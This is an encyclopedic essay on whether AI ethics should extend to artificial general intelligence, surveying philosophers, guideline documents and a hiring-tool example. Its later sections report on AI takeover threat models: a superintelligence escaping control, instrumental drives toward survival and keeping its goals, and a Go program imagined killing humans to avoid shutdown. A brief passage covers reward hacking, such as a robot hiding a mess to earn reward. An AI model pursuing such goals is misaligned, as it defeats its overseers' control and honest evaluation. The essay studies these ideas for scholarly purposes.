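# Should the ethics of AI cover artificial general intelligence?

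## What it would mean for AI ethics to cover general intelligence

AI ethics is the study of what people ought to do about artificial intelligence, including which systems to build, how to use them, and who should answer for the harm they cause. Most of the field's literature deals with systems already in use, such as software that ranks job applicants or recognises faces. Since the 1950s, many AI researchers have also aimed to build a machine with the general intelligence of a human being, and some of the world's richest companies now pursue that goal openly. The dispute about scope is over whether AI ethics should cover this goal or only the systems people already use.

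The scope of AI ethics determines what an ethics committee reviews, what a research fund pays for and which products a law covers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) assesses "general-purpose" AI for governments, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. The 2026 edition narrowed its subject to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. The writers thought their analysis would be most useful where uncertainty was high, and they expected other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, to address the rest.

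Research agendas also limit which systems they cover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers general-purpose AI and leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars. A funder who followed only that agenda would pay for no research on self-driving cars, although an experimental one killed a pedestrian in 2018. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* treats that case as central to the subject.

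### A technique and a level of ability

Machine learning and artificial general intelligence are different kinds of things, though people often ask which of the two ethics should deal with.

Machine learning means building software by fitting it to data rather than writing its rules by hand. Today's leading systems use deep learning, in which data pass through many layers of simple connected units. When the output is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strength of the connections, and the errors shrink over a very large number of examples. This method does not determine how many different things the finished program can do.

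Narrow AI does one task or a few similar ones. Bengio and colleagues give ranking web search results and playing chess as examples. General capability is competence across many different cognitive tasks, including tasks nobody built the system for, and it comes in degrees. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has a high degree of general capability, with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field.

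Some definitions of AGI are stricter than others, which is one reason attempts to measure it give conflicting results. Bengio and colleagues require a system to equal or surpass humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks, and call such a system hypothetical. The definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only the ability to deal with many different and complex tasks that require human-like intelligence. A good chatbot of 2026 comes much closer to meeting the second definition than the first.

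The technique used to build an AI system does not determine how general its abilities are. *AI Thinking*, a paper on how people use AI in practice, lists two ways of making narrow AI: machine learning tailored to one application, and expert systems, in which programmers write down a specialist's rules by hand. Either method can produce a chess program, and the program is narrow in both cases. Twentieth-century researchers hoped to reach general intelligence by programming computers to manipulate symbols, with little or no learning from data. They did not succeed, and today's most general systems are products of machine learning.

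The contrast between machine learning and AGI looked more sensible a few years ago, when learning systems were mostly narrow. In *Ethical Issues of AI*, Stahl (2021) sorted the field into issues of machine learning, issues of life in a digital society, and "metaphysical issues", which he tied mostly to AGI and to the old symbolic AI. But when developers trained very large models on very varied text, the models began to translate, summarise and compose without instruction specific to those tasks, as Klenk (2025) recounts in *The Ethics of Generative AI*. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, by the philosopher Vincent Müller, describes general AI as "now understood to be based mainly on ML". An AI ethics restricted to machine learning therefore already covers the systems that companies are developing towards AGI.

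Breadth of ability is also a poor guide to danger. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt it to many tasks in biology, though its abilities are far narrower than a human's. A self-driving car can run someone over even though it counts as narrow.

### Three things that "covering AGI" can mean

The demand that AI ethics should cover AGI, or should leave it alone, runs together three separate activities.

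Covering general intelligence could mean asking ethical questions about machines that nobody has built, such as whether to build them, how to keep control of them, and whether they could bear responsibility or have interests that count. The argument for starting early is that society may adopt a technology faster than anyone can examine it, and entrenched practices are hard to undo. Klenk raises this worry about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The argument against starting early is that nobody knows what the machines will be like. Stahl thought that speculation about how a superintelligence would behave revealed little beyond the speculator's worldview.

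Forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress, so an ethics of future systems that depends on a date is fragile. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates mass unemployment and the "singularity", the point at which machines match or overtake human capabilities, to 2100 or later. Stahl, writing in 2021, called progress towards AGI exceedingly slow and did not expect AGI for decades. According to Müller's revised entry, most predictions of the past five years fell short of what AI then did. The entry also cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because machines would outdo them within five years, which they did not.

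Setting rules by breadth of ability is a different activity that requires no forecast. A legislator or standards body can set requirements for a system that does many things because its maker cannot list its uses in advance and a fault in the model turns up in every product built on it. The system need not have human-level ability, and the laws on general-purpose models do not require it.

Covering general intelligence could also mean examining the present pursuit of AGI, including what companies promise, what investors pay for, whose labour and electricity go into the work, and who gets a say. All of this can be studied now, and people can act rightly or wrongly in pursuing AGI even if they never achieve it. *How can we ensure that AI is ethical and supports human rights?*, from SHERPA, the project behind Stahl's chapter, observed that human-level AI did not exist but inspired research and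 development. Müller adds that the belief that something important happens at human level drives part of what he calls the current "hyper-investment".

A person can accept any one of these activities and reject the others. Stahl comes close to accepting only the ethics of future systems. He did not think AGI urgent, and he observed that most policy documents ignored it, on the unspoken assumption that it needed no policy. He kept it in his survey because the questions it raises provoke thought among many people besides experts, and because they force people to be clearer about autonomy and responsibility in existing systems. A legislator who thinks AGI a fantasy may still want strict duties for makers of general-purpose models. A critic who is certain that AGI will never arrive has, if anything, more reason than a believer to ask what the money invested in AI companies is for. An engineer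 may work on controlling future machines but oppose any special law for general-purpose models and regard the funding of AI companies as a matter for their investors.

### Where Müller drew the boundary in 2020 and 2026

Müller has set out the scope of AI ethics twice, six years apart, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the 2020 version of his entry, he took AI to include both "technical AI", which automates particular tasks, and "general AI", which aims to create a generally intelligent agent. Most of the entry covered privacy, manipulation, bias, employment and similar matters, and superintelligence came last. He included superintelligence because someone who finds the arguments against a singularity convincing may still be mistaken, and a very harmful outcome deserves discussion even if it is very unlikely. He also presented the opposing view that the "small" problems of actual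 AI need an ethics and there is less need for a "big ethics" of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss.

Müller noted in passing in the 2020 entry that flexible, autonomous systems are more likely to raise new ethical problems than systems confined to a narrow set of tasks. This remark matters more for the scope of AI ethics than the entry's pages on superintelligence. It gives a reason to pay attention to breadth itself, which would hold even if nobody had ever thought of AGI.

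The 2026 revision keeps most of the earlier arrangement but moves AGI closer to the centre. In 2020 AGI was the aim of AI "in some quarters". By 2026 people commonly asked whether AI was on the way to general intelligence, a question Müller leaves open. He gives two examples of why the question matters to ethics. Some people suggest that minor quibbles about AI do not matter compared with the enormous benefits of AGI. The arguments for existential risk from superintelligence also become more urgent as AGI gets closer.

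These reasons support different activities. The growing urgency of existential risk is a reason to judge future systems, though a weaker one for anyone who thinks AGI is remote. Dismissing concerns about today's harms as quibbles is a way to win a present argument, and it calls for an answer even from someone who expects no AGI at all. Answering it means judging the pursuit of AGI by asking how good a promise is, who made it, and how much present harm it can excuse.

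Müller also warns against framing the whole of AI ethics as a matter of risk, and he gives five grounds:

- Some ethical considerations do not concern consequences.
- Where consequences do matter, how to evaluate them is itself an ethical question.
- Technical work on avoiding risk is not part of ethics.
- Some of the bad effects are already happening, so "risk" is the wrong word for them.
- The field should offer a picture of a future worth wanting as well as a list of things to avoid.

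His point about technical work concerns the division of labour, and he still calls technical AI safety a "highly important" task for society. The warning applies directly to AGI, because people who raise AGI so often present it as a risk with a probability attached. They can debate the chance of extinction for a long time without asking whether the public has agreed to the project, or what people would want from such a machine if it worked. Both versions of the entry end with the worry that much of the ethics of AI may be about "an imagined technology".

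### Too broad and too narrow

Klenk proposes a test for where a field's boundaries should lie, which he devised for the ethics of generative AI. He argues that if that field is defined too broadly, nothing separates it from AI ethics or the ethics of technology, since issues such as responsibility and fairness arise in all of them. If it is defined too narrowly, by products such as chatbots or "griefbots", it becomes a set of case studies with no common theme. A well-defined field needs a feature that is common to many uses, has clear ethical weight and distinguishes the technology from similar ones. Novelty and claims about what the technology may become are not enough. Klenk's own candidate is that generative systems encourage people to experience the systems' output as if a person had produced it.

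The ethics of future systems does badly on this test if its only ground is the future potential of AI, which Klenk rules out as a foundation. Breadth of ability does better because it already exists in current systems and matters morally in itself, since it prevents makers from foreseeing how their systems will be used. But a general model also raises the old questions of bias and privacy, and an ethics of breadth that included them all would duplicate AI ethics. The pursuit of AGI has a clear common theme, though a good part of it would fit in business ethics or political economy. The test is also stricter than the question of scope requires. It is a test of whether a subject deserves its own field, and a subject that fails it may still deserve a chapter in an existing one.

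Klenk leaves out AGI and superintelligence because those debates concern systems that become "radically unlike humans", while his subject is technology that people experience as human-like. That reason fits superintelligence well enough but fits AGI badly. Most definitions of AGI use human ability as the standard, and the human-like chatbots that interest Klenk run on the same broad models that companies hope to develop into AGI.

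### A general model inside a hiring tool

Suppose a software firm sells employers a tool that reads job applications and proposes a shortlist. The firm pays an AI company for access to a general model and adds instructions and a screen for recruiters. Bengio and colleagues call such a firm a downstream developer. A well-qualified woman applies for a job, and the tool leaves her off the shortlist.

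The hiring tool already raises many questions in the ethics of machine learning and its uses. Stahl cites recruitment as an area where machine learning has reproduced existing gender bias. Müller explains that such bias is hard to catch because even expert programmers often cannot tell which patterns in the data a system has used. Responsibility is also unclear, because two companies built the tool and the employer relied on it, so each can blame the others. Müller would add that which mathematical notion of fairness the tool should satisfy is an open problem in ethics, while whether employers may discriminate against women is not, since the answer is known. None of these problems depends on whether AGI is possible, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks of hiring algorithms in general.

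A rule about hiring may miss the AI company that trained the model, which may never have thought about recruitment. Rules based on a model's breadth would cover that company. Requiring it to test a general model for bias before release and share the results would help every firm that builds on the model, including those making tools for landlords or banks. But suppose the employer switches to a narrow program fitted to its own past hiring decisions, or to an expert system with a hand-written rule that deducts points for career breaks. The woman would still be rejected, and a rule that applies only to general models would not cover her case.

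The ethics of future systems can start from the present tool. A later model might do all of the recruiter's and the manager's work, and someone has to consider whether a firm may then refuse people a livelihood without any human having looked at them. Another question is whether the machine itself could be to blame. According to Stahl, responsibility usually requires understanding the situation, helping to cause what happens, and having the freedom and power to act. The present tool plainly helps to cause the rejection, but there is little reason to think it meets the other conditions, so the blame returns to the people around it. Stahl kept general intelligence within AI ethics because discussing it can clarify current practice in this way.

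An inquiry into the pursuit of AGI starts further back, with why a general model is used to screen job applications at all. The model may do the job best. Or the AI company may need income while it pursues AGI, and the employer may have heard so much about human-level machines that it no longer checks the shortlist. If an executive answers the woman's complaint by saying that her case is trivial compared with what AGI will do for humanity, this inquiry has to assess that answer, but it cannot establish whether she was the better candidate.

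| Scope | Questions it raises about the hiring tool | Questions it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and its uses | Is the shortlist biased? Can anyone explain it? Who answers to the applicant? | Hand-written systems that do the same harm; why companies build general models |
| Future systems | May a machine take over the whole decision? Could it ever bear responsibility? | Whether this applicant received fair treatment |
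| Breadth of ability | What must the model's maker test and disclose, given that it cannot foresee the uses? | Narrow tools with the same bias; whether the tool suits this employer |
| The pursuit of AGI | Who gains from putting general models into hiring? Do promises about AGI excuse present faults? | Whether the shortlist is accurate; what to do if AGI arrives |

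## General intelligence as AI's first aim and first ethical worry, 1955 to 2014

The researchers who gave artificial intelligence its name hoped to reproduce all of human intelligence. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten people spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College, working from the conjecture that any feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The researchers wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve kinds of problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

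The general aim appeared more in the conjecture than in the plan of work. McCarthy and colleagues split intelligence into topics such as language, abstraction, creativity and networks of artificial neurons, and they hoped for a significant advance on at least one during the summer. They did not describe a single machine that would combine these abilities, or discuss whether anyone should build one or how people would control it.

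In a 1951 passage that appears in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Alan Turing already expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers quickly and, at some stage, to take control. The statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once people set a good enough machine to designing a better one. He thought that nobody would need to work any more, and that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He advised giving the machines the aim of serving human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the first publications on robot ethics and machine ethics to the early 2000s, so this worry is some four decades older than the academic field.

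### Good's intelligence explosion

The version that people still quote is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument runs as follows:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
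4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Gizmodo observes that writers usually leave out the condition about docility, and Chalmers, whose analysis follows, stops his quotation just before it. Without the condition, the passage is only a forecast, with no ethical content. The condition is also awkward because it relies on the machine to help people control it, and only a machine that people already partly control would do so reliably. Good supported building such a machine, and he opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building one early. In the longer extract in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he found it curious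 that people outside science fiction so seldom made the point about the explosion.

Hardly anyone denies that designing machines takes intellect, but philosophers dispute most of the rest of the argument. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restated it in steps that critics could challenge separately. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest prevents it.

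Chalmers argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, human designers ought to be able to produce human-level AI faster. Moving from there to AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, depends on the method. Programmers can usually improve a program or a learning procedure, but making a computer copy of a human brain more exact does not make it more intelligent.

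The argument depends most on the move from AI+ to AI++. This step needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers listed several ways this could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation is followed by gains of 5 per cent and then 2.5 per cent. If the gains keep halving, the total gain over endless generations approaches only about 21 per cent.

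In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) expects returns to diminish in this way because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Drug companies won more than forty approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but they needed far more labour and money to do so because their research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Bottlenecks also limit improvement. If engineers made nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous, the program would run at only ten times its old speed, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before. Thorstad also cites work showing that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

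Chalmers had supported proportionality with the example of Turing, who was better at design than an average person and could design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

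Thorstad's evidence is strong against growth that continues over many orders of magnitude, the claim he attacks, but weaker against a short burst. He concedes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change a model's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety. The mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is consistent with this view. Growth can be faster than exponential without heading for infinity at a fixed date, which would require the time each generation needs to produce the next to fall rapidly towards zero.

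Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends less on general intelligence than it seems to. Chalmers showed that it needs only one ability that can be used to increase itself, such as skill at programming, and a link between that ability and something people care about. A system that was excellent at improving AI programs but poor at most other things could start the explosion. Anyone who takes the explosion seriously therefore has to watch for this kind of skill as well as for human-like breadth.

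### Strong AI, the AI winters and the name "AGI"

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle gave the field's ambition another name, "strong AI". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him describing it as the view that computers with the right programs literally understand and have other mental states. Searle rejected this view and, according to Chalmers, held that even a program that emulated a human brain would not thereby have a mind.

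Strong AI is a thesis about understanding, while AGI refers to how well a machine performs and across how many tasks. A machine could do almost every cognitive task and still understand nothing in Searle's sense, and a program that understood chess but nothing else would confirm strong AI without being AGI. Chalmers therefore set Searle's objection aside and measured intelligence by behaviour alone, since a machine that behaves superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it understands anything. This answer works for questions about safety, but it does not help with what people might owe to the machine.

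By Searle's time the general project was in trouble. Symbol-manipulating programs and the rival brain-inspired networks both ran into serious problems during the "AI winters", slumps that the Stanford entry dates to between about 1975 and 1995. Researchers moved into specialised disciplines such as image recognition and robotics, where they often avoided the discredited name "AI". They had almost entirely given up the general aim, without announcing it. Machine ethics thus began when most engineers were building specialised systems, which may partly explain why later writers could treat general intelligence as optional.

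A small group still wanted to pursue general intelligence directly, and it has held a conference series called "Artificial General Intelligence" since 2008. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the 2014 *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky called AGI the emerging term for "real" AI and cited Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's 2007 edited volume, *Artificial General Intelligence*. The term's meaning was not quite settled. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox used AGI for any AI at roughly human level or above, but noted that some people kept the term for engineered systems, excluding copies of human brains.

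Yampolskiy and Fox gave one of the earliest direct answers to the question of whether the ethics of AI should cover AGI. They proposed that philosophers extend machine ethics from existing systems, all of which they rated below human level in general intelligence, to AGI and especially to superhuman machines. They complained that most papers in machine ethics did little more than argue over which school of human ethics to program in, such as Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish ethics. They wanted a new branch of engineering that would give machines human-friendly values and prove that the machines kept those values as they improved themselves.

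### Bostrom and Yudkowsky's rules for narrow systems

Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, were both studying machines more intelligent than humans. Their chapter still begins with a mortgage application, because they divided the subject by how general and how human-like a machine's mind is and started with the narrowest systems.

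In their example, a bank uses machine learning to recommend which applications to approve, and a rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that the program isn't given applicants' race. But approvals of black applicants have been falling, and when someone submits ten apparently equally qualified applications, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the program uses a complicated neural network, nobody may be able to find out why, but with a simpler method, such as a decision tree, an auditor might discover that it relies on addresses in poor districts.

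Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a program which takes over work with a social side "inherits the social requirements" of that work. They name five main criteria:

- Responsibility, so that somebody answers for a failure. An official who fears the blame for overriding a machine may prefer to let the machine decide.
- Transparency, so that people can find out how the program reached its decision.
- Auditability, so that an outsider can check the program, as the auditor does in the mortgage case.
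- Incorruptibility, so that nobody can trick the program. A luggage scanner must still recognise a pistol when a smuggler puts a specially designed shape next to it.
- Predictability, so that people know what to expect. Courts follow precedent partly so that people can write contracts knowing how judges will treat them.

They add, less solemnly, that the program should not leave innocent victims screaming with frustration, and say the list is incomplete. It omits fairness, which is odd because it follows a case of racial discrimination. Writers of AI ethics guidelines adopted several of the criteria in the following decade.

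These criteria belong to the job, so they apply to a general model given that job just as they would to a human loan officer. Likewise, the rejected applicant in the hiring example deserves an explanation whatever kind of program read her application. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude their chapter by saying that current AI raises few ethical issues that the design of cars or power plants does not. Their own mortgage case suggests otherwise, because designing a car does not involve explaining a decision to a rejected applicant.

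### Safety in settings nobody listed

The chapter's main claim about AGI is that its safety needs a different kind of assurance. A toaster's designer considers what happens when bread meets a heating element and makes sure the result is safe. The toaster may catch fire if somebody puts cloth in it, because the designer did not plan for cloth. The designers of a nuclear reactor work the same way on a larger scale, listing the valves, computers and temperatures that could fail and making each failure harmless.

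This method begins to fail with chess. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, played only chess, but its programmers could not have listed a good move for every position because there are far too many. A list of their own preferred moves would also have made the program no stronger than they were, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov. They gave up the ability to predict Deep Blue's particular moves and relied instead on knowing that those moves would tend to lead to a win.

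A general system would act in thousands of settings, including some that neither its designers nor its users had imagined. People already do this, having walked on the Moon although none of their ancestors had faced anything like a vacuum. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that nobody can list the safe behaviours of such a machine one by one, so its designers must specify good behaviour by its results, for example that the consequences do not harm humans. This works only if the machine itself foresees the consequences of what it does. An inspector would then have to check what the machine is trying to achieve, since nobody can check its behaviour in every setting. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this puts the engineer in an unenviable position, like someone who promises that an aeroplane is very safe without knowing how it will fly.

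The chess example supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw from it. Deep Blue was a very narrow program, and it was unpredictable because it was good at chess. Breadth adds an open-ended list of settings and the lack of an agreed rule for winning, since "not harmful to humans", unlike checkmate, has no exact definition. Some narrow systems share part of the difficulty. A self-driving car has one task but still meets situations its makers never listed. Breadth therefore makes the problem worse by degrees, with no sharp line between narrow AI and AGI. This is a reason to require more assurance from broader systems well before anyone builds a human-level machine.

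Two parts of the chapter are also in tension. A program in a social role should be predictable to the people it governs, but a general system's particular actions may be unpredictable even when its programmers have done everything right. Bostrom and Yudkowsky treated these as problems for different machines. When an employer puts a general model into a hiring tool, both problems arise in the same product. An applicant can be confident that the model usually aims at good results and still not know how it will treat her.

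### Moral status and the capacity to suffer

The chapter then turns to how people should treat machines. A being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that some ways of treating it are wrong for its own sake. A rock has no moral status, so crushing it does not wrong the rock. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss sentience and sapience, two properties that philosophers commonly connect with moral status. Sentience is the capacity for experience, such as feeling pain. Sapience is a set of capacities that go with higher intelligence, including self-awareness and the ability to respond to reasons.

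Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose two principles for artificial minds. The principle of substrate non-discrimination holds that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functions and the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. They compare preferring carbon to silicon with preferring one skin colour to another. The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination makes the same claim about beings that differ only in how they came to exist. Most people already accept this for humans. They think a child conceived by in vitro fertilisation counts as much as any other child, and even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned child would too. Both principles concern the moral status a computer would have if it were conscious, and neither implies that a computer can be conscious.

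On this account, a machine does not need general capability to have moral status. A sentient machine without language or other higher abilities would be like a mouse, and hurting it would be wrong without a strong enough reason. A machine that combined sentience with the sapience of a normal adult would have the same full moral status as a human.

It is harder to say whether capability without sentience could be enough for moral status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a machine that reasons and behaves like a person but feels nothing. They leave open whether such a being is possible and whether it would have any moral status. Even if it did, that would be because it was self-aware and responsive to reasons, and a system can do many tasks without being either. A high score on a broad range of tasks therefore shows neither that a system has moral status nor that it lacks it, so AGI is the wrong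 threshold for when an ethics of AI should begin to consider the question.

A broad range of abilities makes evidence of feeling in an AI system harder to interpret. People readily attribute feelings to one another because other humans behave as they do and have similar brains. An artificial system may behave in these ways without having anything like a human brain. A broadly capable chatbot can describe pain fluently because it learned from text by people who felt it, so its description is weak evidence that it feels anything.

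Bostrom and Yudkowsky reported wide agreement that the AI systems of their day had no moral status. But by 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, said it was highly uncertain whether its models had moral status, and it had taken steps against their abuse as a precaution.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, objects that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, and he considers concern for their welfare dangerous. If he is right that the models feel nothing, Anthropic's precautions do not benefit them. Neither side has a test for sentience, and the two principles cannot be used as one because they apply only once somebody knows what a machine experiences.

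Software can also have properties that make familiar moral rules hard to apply. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a computer copy of a human mind running a thousand times faster than a brain, so that one second feels like about 17 minutes. A court that sentenced it to four years in prison would have to decide whether to count the years by the clock or as the mind experiences them. Such a mind might also copy itself within minutes. Most societies let people decide how many children to have and also provide for children whose parents cannot, but they could hardly keep both rules for a population that doubled every hour. These problems come from running a mind on a computer, so a sentient program with narrow abilities would raise them too.

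### Intelligence without good aims

Good had made the outcome depend on whether the machine would be docile. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, offered two theses for why people should not expect intelligence to bring docility. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on another axis at right angles to it. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have superhuman skill at these and have no final goal except calculating the digits of pi.

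He allows some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. He can hold the thesis without denying that there are moral facts. Even if anyone who fully grasped those facts would act on them, a machine might plan very well but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom names five: survival, keeping one's present final goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and more resources. The machine that calculates pi could use more computers to find more digits, and people who might switch it off would be an obstacle. Even a machine with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could go on acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had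 made 32, if checking used up nothing it valued. Bostrom allows that some agents may not behave this way. An agent with trustworthy advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one with equally powerful rivals may lose more than it gains by expanding.

The orthogonality thesis is easy to overstate. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any motivation from the much stronger claim that all such combinations are about equally likely. Bostrom's definition supports only the weaker claim. Under that claim, a superintelligence could have terrible goals, but how likely that is depends on how people build it.

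Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. This requires general intelligence like a human's, but more of it. The second premise is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. This requires instrumental intelligence, which is skill in pursuing a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept each premise in its own sense, but then the conclusion does not follow. If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout, the second premise becomes doubtful, since humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a superintelligence should be able to as well. If it means instrumental intelligence throughout, they see no reason why the machine would ever look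 beyond its task, just as existing programs that play Go better than any human pose no threat.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. The argument for existential risk requires the program to realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but never to think that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, because a system that can think beyond the game enough to consider murder should also be able to ask whether winning is worth it.

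Müller and Cannon are right that the argument needs a premise about this, which its defenders often leave unstated. But a machine might think the thought and remain unmoved by it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he did not want to kill people and could foresee that the pill would lead him to do so. A machine whose only final goal was to win at Go would have the same kind of reason to refuse a change of goal. Müller and Cannon consider whether a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation, and reply that this claim would need its own argument. They also point out that humans do revise their goals after reflection. This shows that an intelligent being can revise its goals, but the argument for risk needs only a realistic chance that some superintelligence would not. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality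 and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, also concludes that the argument survives.

Müller and Cannon acknowledge that they may be mistaken, and they think existential risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. Such a system would not need human-like breadth or the ability to reflect on its goals, so an ethics of AI that excluded AGI would still have to address it.

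## What AI ethics guidelines said about AGI, 2016 to 2021

From about 2016, governments, companies and professional bodies published many sets of AI principles, mostly about systems already in use. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 of the best known. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of them, and transparency in 15. He reported that none of the 21 discussed a malevolent AGI or threats to human existence. At least five did, including one from the White House, but he was probably right that most guideline writers gave the subject little or no space.

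### Guidelines for systems already in use

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the Obama administration's National Science and Technology Council, linked the new ethical concerns to wider deployment of AI. Organisations had begun to use AI for important decisions about people, often in place of procedures run by staff, which raised questions of fairness and accountability. Two White House reports on "big data" had raised the same concerns in 2014, so the concerns would probably have arisen even if nobody had called the software AI.

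Guideline writers also asked for transparency, because engineers often cannot find a clear reason for a machine learning model's decision. They included privacy because the models learned from large amounts of personal data, which companies collected through social media, phone apps and household devices.

Hagendorff argues that companies also publish ethics guidelines to suggest to legislators that the industry can govern itself and needs no new laws. He doubts that the guidelines have much other effect. In an experiment he cites, researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to make a series of work-related ethical decisions. Those who had seen the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics answered no differently from those who had not. If that result holds for AI guidelines, what they said about AGI is better evidence of what their writers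 thought important than of what engineers did.

### The White House report of October 2016

White House officials discussed AGI but judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The worst outcome they described was human extinction, after an intelligence explosion that escapes human control.

Their main reason was that the government should do "almost exactly the same" things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. They recommended dealing with the security, privacy and safety risks of existing systems, which would build the capacity to deal with worse risks, and funding some research on longer-term capabilities. If they are right, a government can act before deciding whether AGI is possible.

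Some technical problems interested both people concerned with the long term and people building products. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), collects comments that companies, scientific societies and campaigners sent to the White House that summer. Bostrom's institute at Oxford asked for research on several problems that it thought mattered for the long term, including how to supervise a system that gets little feedback and how to prevent "reward hacking", in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. Alex Kozak of X, Google's former research arm for ambitious projects, recommended work on the same two problems to improve products, and gave the example of a cleaning robot that covers up a mess to earn its reward.

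Andrew Critch of MIRI argued that work on present systems might be poor preparation for superintelligent ones. Machine learning had advanced quickly because researchers built systems and observed the results. Critch accepted that this method was useful for the systems of 2016, but thought it was the wrong approach to a superintelligent machine, which needed a theory that people could apply before switching it on. He thought success with those systems could even strengthen the wrong habits. The White House officials did not answer this point directly, though their call for long-term research is compatible with it.

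The officials also relied on a forecast. The private-sector experts they consulted agreed that general AI was at least decades away, and the report's introductory letter calls human-level general intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. Half of that period has now passed. The officials asked researchers which signs of progress to watch for, and the answers included a single system that handles broader and less structured tasks, one method that does the work of several, and learning that transfers from one application to another. Language models have since made much of this progress, which within a few years weakened the officials' case for leaving general AI out of current policy.

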